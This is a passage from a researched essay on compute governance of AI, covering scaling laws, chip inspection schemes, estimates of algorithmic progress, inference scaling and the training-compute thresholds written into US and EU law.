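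OpenAI acted on those numbers within months with GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model Kaplan and colleagues had trained for their fits. Its training compute, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, was within the margin of error of the point where they expected their equations to break down. The laws suggested that GPT-3 was worth training, but they could not guarantee the result.

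Some of the people behind the bet then left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that a group there had come to believe more strongly than most that models would keep improving with more compute, with "almost no end", and that scaling also had to be accompanied by safety. Neuron Makers, an online history, lists Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, among those who left with him in late 2020. These three and Amodei were four of the Kaplan paper's ten authors.

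### Inspecting the chips

Meanwhile, policy researchers were working out how to check what a chip had been used for. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), another report led by Brundage, describes remote attestation, in which a secret key stored in a computer signs a measurement of the system so that others can confirm remotely that the measurement is genuine. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University turned ideas like this into a design for inspections.

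Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addresses the problem that the same hardware can train a useful model or one meant for crime. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Under Shavit's scheme, firmware (software built into the chip) occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random and check, together with the owner, that re-running the training in the transcript would produce the saved weights. Weights that match no transcript point to an undeclared run. The owner hands over only hashes, short codes computed from the files, so the data and the model stay confidential. Countries that make chips also keep track of them so that nobody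 can build up a hidden stock.

Random checks can work because a large training run occupies many chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

In this scheme, inspectors examine the chips to enforce rules that can cover other things, such as the training data, the training method or the finished model's test scores. Shavit lists total training compute as an indicator of capability, but says that extrapolating scaling laws cannot yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do. He leaves the choice of limits to future research.

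He also acknowledges gaps in the scheme. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features it needs. It would miss small training runs and copies of already trained models. The design is still at the research stage. After a workshop, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) listed open questions in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats engineering and installing such mechanisms as work to be done.

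### The full argument

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 February 2024, makes the most complete case for compute governance. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) were a group of nineteen from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes. They credit Hwang as one of the first to see the subject's importance.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is crucial to the most advanced models, and that governments cannot prevent the worst harms by policing only how people use AI. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, thieves can steal it, and anyone who has the weights can pass them on. Governments therefore also need some influence over development, by monitoring or controlling one of its inputs. Sastry and colleagues prefer compute to the other inputs because it has four properties.

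Compute is detectable. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A data centre that size would be hard to hide, even underground. But seeing the building does not reveal what the chips inside are computing, which is the problem Shavit set out to solve.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. By contrast, people can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

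Compute is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, whereas a research team's talent has no comparable unit.

A few companies dominate the chip supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips to other companies' designs. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

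Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, like this:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

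The ratings are judgements, rather than measurements, of how easy each input is to govern. They do not cover how much each input contributes to a model's abilities.

These properties could let governments use compute to gain more visibility, meaning knowledge of who is developing what. They could estimate from public information which companies and countries can build advanced models, require cloud providers to report very large computing jobs, or keep an international register of AI chips. They might also monitor how customers use the chips without reading their data, since training and running a model produce different patterns of network traffic.

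Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. A government could subsidise defensive or medical projects, reserve capacity for poorer countries, or contribute to a joint international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. The most ambitious proposal is a reserve that would buy most new AI chips and release them at a chosen rate, much as a central bank manages the money supply.

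Enforcement means making developers obey rules. Chipmakers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody can assemble a huge cluster, or build in a licence that a regulator must renew. Another design would require several parties to approve a large training run before it starts, as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call such technical enforcement highly speculative.

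The group's members disagree about which measures would be desirable, and they warn that monitoring could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power. They would exempt small-scale computing from these controls, even though they accept that a specialised model trained with little compute could be dangerous.

### Which premises need a scaling law?

Only the premise that compute is crucial to capability draws on scaling laws, and it has other support. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar took at least two years to double, so developers must have been spending much more on compute, presumably because they found it worthwhile. Sastry and colleagues also cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton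 argues that methods able to exploit more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. This evidence is not fully independent of scaling laws, since some of the spending after 2020 came from developers who believed in them.

The four properties don't depend on the scaling laws, because they are facts about chips and factories. If adding compute reduced loss half as fast, ASML would still be the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The scaling laws would also hold if a thousand small firms made the chips, but compute would then be a poor lever for governance, however much it mattered to AI performance.

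Detectability is a partial exception. AI chips are physical objects, but a training run is easy to notice only if it needs tens of thousands of them, and developers build clusters that large because they expect larger training runs to produce more capable models. If someone could train an equally capable model on a few hundred chips, governments could still count the chips but would have more trouble finding the run. Shavit says his system is useful only as long as the most advanced models need large-scale training.

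A policy relies more on scaling laws when it uses compute to measure danger than when it uses compute to decide where to intervene. A chip register or inspection scheme can work whatever the scaling exponent is, as long as large training runs matter. A rule that singles out models by their training compute relies on a link between that compute and what the models can do. Sastry and colleagues defend training compute as a good high-level proxy for the risk from general-purpose frontier models, though not for some narrower systems.

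### What the laws added

OpenAI was already counting training compute in 2018. Kaplan's team later showed that a language model's loss followed compute closely and hardly depended on the network's shape, so an outsider could apparently judge a model by its training compute without knowing how its developer had designed it. This made compute attractive as a regulatory measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024), Heim and Koessler called it the most suitable metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny.

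The laws also made forecasting look possible. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments combine the laws with trends in chips, spending and algorithms to anticipate future capabilities. They cite, among other examples, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that estimates how much compute it would take to train a model able to do most intellectual work.

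The scaling laws also made the argument look precise. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law and wrote that they "go beyond mere observation to provide a predictive framework". The framework predicts loss, whereas regulators care about danger, and later papers tend to drop this distinction. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reprinted Kaplan's chart, noting that Hoffmann's team had found different curves but that the "strong returns to scale" remained. They did add that the laws are unreliable for individual tasks. In 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed treating AI chips like enriched uranium. It said the laws had held across fifteen orders of magnitude, compared with eight in Kaplan's own compute trend, and concluded that export controls substantially limit what rogue actors can do.

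### Why compute and not something else?

One explanation is that governments regulate what they can count, and the early documents strongly support it. OpenAI said in 2018 that it tracked compute because it could be counted, and Hwang made ease of monitoring central to his case, both before Kaplan et al. published their scaling exponents. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, add that compute suited export controls, which agencies write as numerical limits and enforce by licensing shipments. They also stress the influence of Ben Buchanan, who named data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad" in 2020. OpenAI had listed the same three factors two years earlier, but Buchanan told national security officials that the United States had a lasting advantage in compute.

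Another explanation is that a small community worked on scaling, forecasting and policy at the same time, which acknowledgements and author lists partly support. *AI and compute* and the Kaplan paper both thank Jack Clark, a co-author of the February 2018 report on malicious use. Amodei and Hernandez also thanked Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, and Kaplan's team thanked Hernandez and Cotra. Kaplan and Girish Sastry are both listed as authors of the GPT-3 paper, as cited in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022). Sastry was later first author of the 2024 report, which Brundage and Avin also helped write. Some funding was shared too, as Open Philanthropy partly supported Kaplan, according to the acknowledgements of *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021).

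These links show that the same people read each other's drafts, which would have helped the idea spread quickly, but not that anyone adopted it out of loyalty or because of a grant. Hwang and Shavit also wrote from outside the AI companies, and anyone can check the argument about chips and factories. The fact that compute can be counted explains more, because it accounts for the choice of compute both before and after 2020. It cannot explain why a list of questions in 2018 had become a legal requirement by 2023. The scaling laws probably contributed to that change, but so did the success of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the two effects can't be separated using the documents.

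Gupta and Reddie's main complaint is that policymakers slid from treating compute as a bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a measure of how easily someone could turn AI into a weapon. This criticism is fair to some later uses of the argument, but less fair to Sastry and colleagues, who say that dangerous specialised systems may need little compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord points to a different assumption, that developers would keep rapidly scaling up the initial training of their models. He writes that people widely expected this to continue indefinitely and built many approaches to AI governance on it. Hwang had warned in 2018 that compute might not keep its importance, as did Shavit in 2023.

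## How much of AI progress comes from training compute?

A developer can improve its models by using more compute in training, by letting the finished model use more compute for each answer, or by finding a better network design, training procedure or selection of training text. Toby Ord has complained that much of AI governance took rapid growth in initial training compute for granted. His complaint matters most if AI progress came from that growth.

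Scaling laws alone cannot show how much of AI progress comes from training compute. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams each compared training runs of different sizes that used much the same method, so their formulas describe how much extra compute improves a model when the method stays fixed. To explain progress over time, one would also need to know how much training compute grew and how much the methods improved.

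### Chinchilla saved compute

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on the same compute because of a better method, training a smaller model on more data, though people usually cite it as a result about scale. By Hoffmann's published formula, a model with a good balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a two- to fourfold compute saving for the largest models of the time.

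Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by savings of this kind. If a new method reaches the old method's performance with a third of the compute, its gain is 3. Multiplying the gain by the compute actually used gives effective compute:

effective compute = gain from better methods × training compute

If a new method needs only a third of the compute to reach the same performance, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This calculation assumes that the method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, and recent work has cast doubt on that.

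### How fast has training compute grown?

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown roughly 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla.

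Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer. They may not be able to extend training time much further. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the growth in compute for the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because they started with a modest share of it. They cannot do this indefinitely.

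The fivefold rate is also an average since 2020 and may be too high for the latest part of the period. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Something other than training compute must therefore have been improving.

### How fast have methods improved?

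Ho's 2024 study is the usual starting point. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and scores on standard collections of text. They took Chinchilla's formula and replaced the number of parameters N and tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow over time even if the real ones stay the same:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

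Here Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Because compute is roughly 6ND, the compute needed for a given performance falls at a rate of a + b, halving every ln 2/(a + b) years.

They tried about 90 versions of this model and chose among them mainly by how well each predicted the performance of language models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI lists a later calculation with updated data that widened this interval to between 1.5 and 64.

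Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods since 2014 had improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, compute accounts for a little under 60% of the combined growth. They also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to average how much each factor lowers the model's predicted error. By that measure, compute scaling accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for the rest.

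Ho and colleagues note that no pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, and that they got the number by extending a yearly rate over nine years. Their model also treats every laboratory as equally good at a given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result substantially in either direction, an argument Ho now calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

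In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, swapped out its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains over an LSTM, the main kind of language model before the transformer, multiplied to 21.7 times, but the gain with everything combined was only 7.9 times. Even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total stayed under 100 times.

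They attribute the missing factor to scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute grows. If the reducible loss falls as C^−p with the old method and C^−q with the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p, then the factor by which the new method saves compute grows as C^(1 − p/q). If the exponents were equal, this factor would be constant, as the definition of effective compute requires. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

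When their results are extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in their series, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's reduces it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else in their tally by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 per year. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a budget within reach of almost anyone, a decade of better algorithms would have been worth only about 20 times more compute, less than the improvement in hardware.

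The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same refinement, which halves the compute they need at any size. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63% a year even though the algorithm never changes, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. If the baseline is an ordinary transformer, the gain is always a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero. Some of what Ho and colleagues counted as a steady flow of new ideas may have been a few old ideas yielding larger gains as compute budgets grew.

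The evidence for Gundlach's result is still thin. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figure is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. Kaplan's exponent was also estimated from small models, and it turned out to be wrong. The measured exponent for transformers, 0.093, agrees with Porian's, but there is little published work on how LSTMs scale, and better-tuned ones might narrow the gap. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better designs lowered the scaling curve without making it steeper. I trust the direction of Gundlach's result more than its size, because other studies have also found that transformers beat LSTMs by more at larger scales.

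### Is it the algorithms or the data?

Ho's study could not separate better algorithms from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

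The combined saving was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. This is far below 44, the product of the separate gains, so here too the improvements overlap. Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting text may help small models more than large ones. They also argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of that benefit.

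Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, but allowed that new network designs and training procedures had begun to matter more. Developers often get better data through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. This makes it harder to account for the compute behind a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The reduction looks so large partly because the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

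Ho's own best guess has risen since 2024. Counting all training, including what follows the initial run, he puts the saving at around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and adds that the number might change with what he had for breakfast. If compute grows fivefold a year, each estimate implies a different share for compute in the growth of effective compute, again on a logarithmic scale:

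| Estimate | Yearly saving from better methods | Share due to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 62% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 41% |

Within Ho's interval alone, the share ranges from 29% to 70%. The rows also measure different things over different periods, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured when such figures happen to agree. It lists three published estimates of 3- to 4-fold improvement a year and argues that two concern the efficiency of training, while the third concerns the cost of running a model.

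### Thinking for longer

None of these estimates fully captures the change that began in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Developers first pre-train such a model on text, the stage that the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas describe, and then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer, and training strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to correct answers.

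OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics exam rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in accuracy again required multiplying the compute.

A model's total training compute includes reinforcement learning but not inference compute, which the model uses when it answers. A developer pays for training once, but for longer answers every time someone asks a question. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, although the gains tend to level off after a few factors of ten.

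Training models to reason had a large effect on progress. Since the first reasoning models, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training and reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence against equating progress with bigger pre-training runs, but weaker evidence against the importance of compute, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of it. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

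### Ord's two futures

Ord wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025, a few months after several discouraging reports about pre-training. In November 2024, The Information reported that improvements in OpenAI's GPT models were slowing. Unnamed employees at leading laboratories told other journalists that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions headlines declaring that scaling was dead, and GPT-4.5's disappointing reception in February 2025 seemed to confirm them.

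These reports don't show that the scaling laws have failed. Ord suggests the laws may still hold while developers can no longer exploit them quickly, perhaps because good text is running out. He cites court documents in which Meta's Llama team called a library of pirated books essential for matching the best models. Modest gains are also roughly what a power law predicts.

Ord argues that a new model's effects would arrive more slowly if developers used their next hundredfold increase in compute for longer answers. A company finishes training with enough chips to run a huge number of copies of the model, but it can run only 1% as many if each copy needs 100 times the compute. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to study them. Stolen or freely published weights would be worth less, since whoever holds them still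 has to pay for inference. Richer users would get better answers. Inference can also be spread across many data centres, which are harder to monitor than one large site.

Training compute would be a less reliable guide to what a model can do if the model used more compute at inference. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. His rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of extra inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pre-training compute. An increase of 10,000 times is four orders of magnitude, so the rule gives 2.8, close to the three in his example. The example assumes that performance keeps rising over all four orders of magnitude, but Ord concedes that many techniques level off sooner.

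In Ord's other case, developers use inference to train the next model. They could let a model reason at length, keep its best proofs, programs or essays, and train a new model on them. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. A network suggested moves, a search program used the network to look many moves ahead, and the network then learned to predict the search's better choices directly. The improved network made the search better too, and the cycle repeated. Ord thinks that if this works for general reasoning, models' abilities could grow very rapidly inside a laboratory, out of public view.

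Ord (2025) softened parts of the argument later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He writes there that inference at deployment may "complicate" governance by compute thresholds, whereas in the February essay he had written of breaking it. But he also warns that someone who wants help with one biological weapon needs only a few very good answers, and can afford to spend heavily on each.

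Progress since then looks like a mixture of his two cases, with pre-training continuing alongside. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that techniques applied after initial training account for a growing share of the improvement, but that more compute for initial training still helps. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pre-training problems. The slowdown of late 2024 now looks more like a difficulty at particular companies than an end to the gains from scaling pre-training.

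### What do the laboratories say?

AI companies have the best data on this question, and their accounts conflict. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant acceleration from AI doing research. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and greater organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, which reports on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

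Google's explanation supports the view that more compute still produces progress at the frontier. But it is a company's explanation of a single score, and it groups compute with investment, which could include hiring researchers who find better methods. About six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasized a different factor. He told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to build their successors were a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases, the first of which was Argon (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Both statements could be true if AI assistance mostly offset the growing difficulty of research, but neither includes figures that would let an outsider check.

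*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by METR, a group that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and including other companies' models lowers the speed-up to 1.4 times.

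METR's finding concerns the change in the speed of progress. Compute that grows at a constant rate could supply much of the progress in both periods, but it would not explain why the later one was faster. AI systems that do research also run on compute, so any progress they contribute depends on inference compute.

Google's spending is perhaps better evidence than its explanations. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in a podcast interview that the company's cloud business gives up short-term revenue to give frontier research the chips. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview by 龙玥, also quotes him as saying that some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient algorithms.

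### Why the shares stay uncertain

An experiment could in principle separate the effects of compute and methods. It would train one model with 2020's methods and today's compute, and another with today's methods and 2020's compute, then compare both with a 2020 model and a current one. Patel and Han did a small version of the test with today's methods and older compute. Nobody has a reason to pay for the other test, which would mean spending a frontier budget on an obsolete model. Historical data cannot replace it because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, developers introduced new methods and larger budgets at the same time.

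Even that experiment would leave out the compute researchers used to find the methods. They test ideas by training models, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Other ideas may look useless in small models, so a laboratory short of compute might never discover that they work. Hoffmann's team needed over 400 training runs to find a better way to split a compute budget between model size and training data. Chinchilla's training total doesn't include the compute for those runs, yet the saving counts as algorithmic progress.

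*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out how much depends on this. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms, A, by training compute, T. An extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Under the usual model, a sudden leap in A raises capability at once. Under the alternative, it does nothing further once A exceeds T, until someone builds more data centres. The same paper offers another reading of Gundlach's result, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. Had it been scarce, they might have looked for algorithms that work well in small ones, and past data contain no record of how many they would have found.

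## Do training-compute thresholds catch the right models?

A compute threshold is a number of training operations set in law. A developer that trains a model with more operations than that takes on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. Governments wrote the first thresholds in 2023 and 2024, when the most capable models were generally the ones trained with the most compute. Developers have since learned to build more capable models with less compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year fall below California's threshold.

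### The lines in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first line, and most American lawmakers have copied its number.

| Law or bill | Line (operations) | What developers above it must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
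| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | Guard against catastrophic harm, hire auditors, keep a shutdown switch | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
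| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ | Follow safety rules for frontier models | Circulating in Congress in October 2026 |
| California AB 1 | 10²⁵ | Meet tougher versions of SB 53's duties and host outside evaluators | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |

Illinois also has a law, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, groups with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 1047 would have gone further than any of these laws. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, it placed obligations on computing providers and auditors as well as developers.

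Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Among federal proposals, the compute threshold under debate is the one in Anthropic's draft. Members of Congress outlined two other proposals on 19 November, a revised FRONTIER Act and a SAFE AI Act, but the debate about those has been over other issues. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) highlights the FRONTIER Act's federal floor for AI legislation and its new category of catastrophic risk, which covers AI that trains its own successors.

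The totals cover more than the initial training run. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Neither counts the computation a model uses to answer, so a model that reasons for an hour can have the same total as one that replies at once.

### Where the numbers came from

The drafters set their thresholds with existing models in mind. In October 2023, no publicly known model had reached the 10²⁶ operations specified in Biden's order, so the order applied only to the next generation. Two months later, European negotiators settled on 10²⁵, which covered the best models already on sale. The European Commission identified these as GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Biden's order also set a much lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which implies that the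 same number of operations can carry very different risks.

Scaling laws could not have provided a better threshold, because none of them identifies an amount of compute at which models become dangerous. For a model with the best split of size and data, Hoffmann's published formula gives a loss of 1.85 nats at 10²⁵ operations, 1.80 at 10²⁶ and 1.77 at 10²⁷. The loss falls smoothly through both legal thresholds. Particular abilities do sometimes appear abruptly, but the amount of compute required can differ between model families. GPT-3 and LaMDA both improved abruptly at three-digit arithmetic, but at amounts of training compute that differed by about a factor of five.

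A compute threshold based on one year's models has to change over time, and the direction depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, it has to fall as methods improve. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 2.6 × 10²⁵ three years later at the yearly reduction in compute that Patel and Han estimate, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ at Gundlach's rate, and about 5 × 10²⁴ at the rate in Ho's 2024 study. But a threshold for watching the newest and least understood models has to rise, because the largest training runs keep growing and a low threshold soon covers dozens of models that nobody considers advanced. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025.

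Most of these laws allow their thresholds to be adjusted, though California's process is not quick. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. SB 1047, whose text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let a state agency define the models it covered from 2027. Early versions of SB 53 gave officials a similar power, but legislators removed it. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the Legislature can act on the recommendation.

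### Compute as a first filter

Thresholds are most defensible in a limited role. Heim and Koessler would use training compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations and risk assessments to determine what the developer has to do. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, with Heim as a co-author, took much the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, also treats compute as an initial filter and advises against making it the only test.

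Training compute works well as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. Tests of a model's abilities have to wait until the model exists, and by then someone may have stolen it or the company may be using it internally. Outsiders can check a declared compute total against the developer's chips and electricity use. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also exempts nearly everyone, since very few organisations can pay for a run that large.

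If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer fills in some forms and the evaluators find nothing, which corrects the mistake. But nobody evaluates a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so no later stage can correct that mistake. A threshold used as a filter should therefore be low and require little of developers at first.

The EU comes fairly close to this design. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing it, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as test results or the number of business users. SB 53 has neither provision, so no evaluation can add a model to the law's coverage or remove one. Heim and Koessler's argument for using thresholds as filters therefore supports Article 51 well but SB 53 much less.

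### The objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the fullest technical case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed out that small models often outperform much larger ones. For instance, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon 180B, which was released seven months earlier and has 22 times as many parameters. Cohere made the same argument in its policy work. It has a commercial interest in the question because it builds smaller models than its largest rivals, though this doesn't make Hooker's examples wrong.

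Her example is somewhat weaker when measured in operations, the unit the laws use. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule they took roughly 7 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a factor of five apart. Ranking them by compute still puts the two models in the wrong order, and the two legal thresholds are themselves only a factor of ten apart.

Defenders of the filter can accept all of this, because they claim only that the dangerous models will be among those trained with the most compute, not that compute ranks models correctly. That claim could still be false, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave an early reason to doubt it. DeepSeek's models fell below SB 53's compute threshold when the bill became law, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

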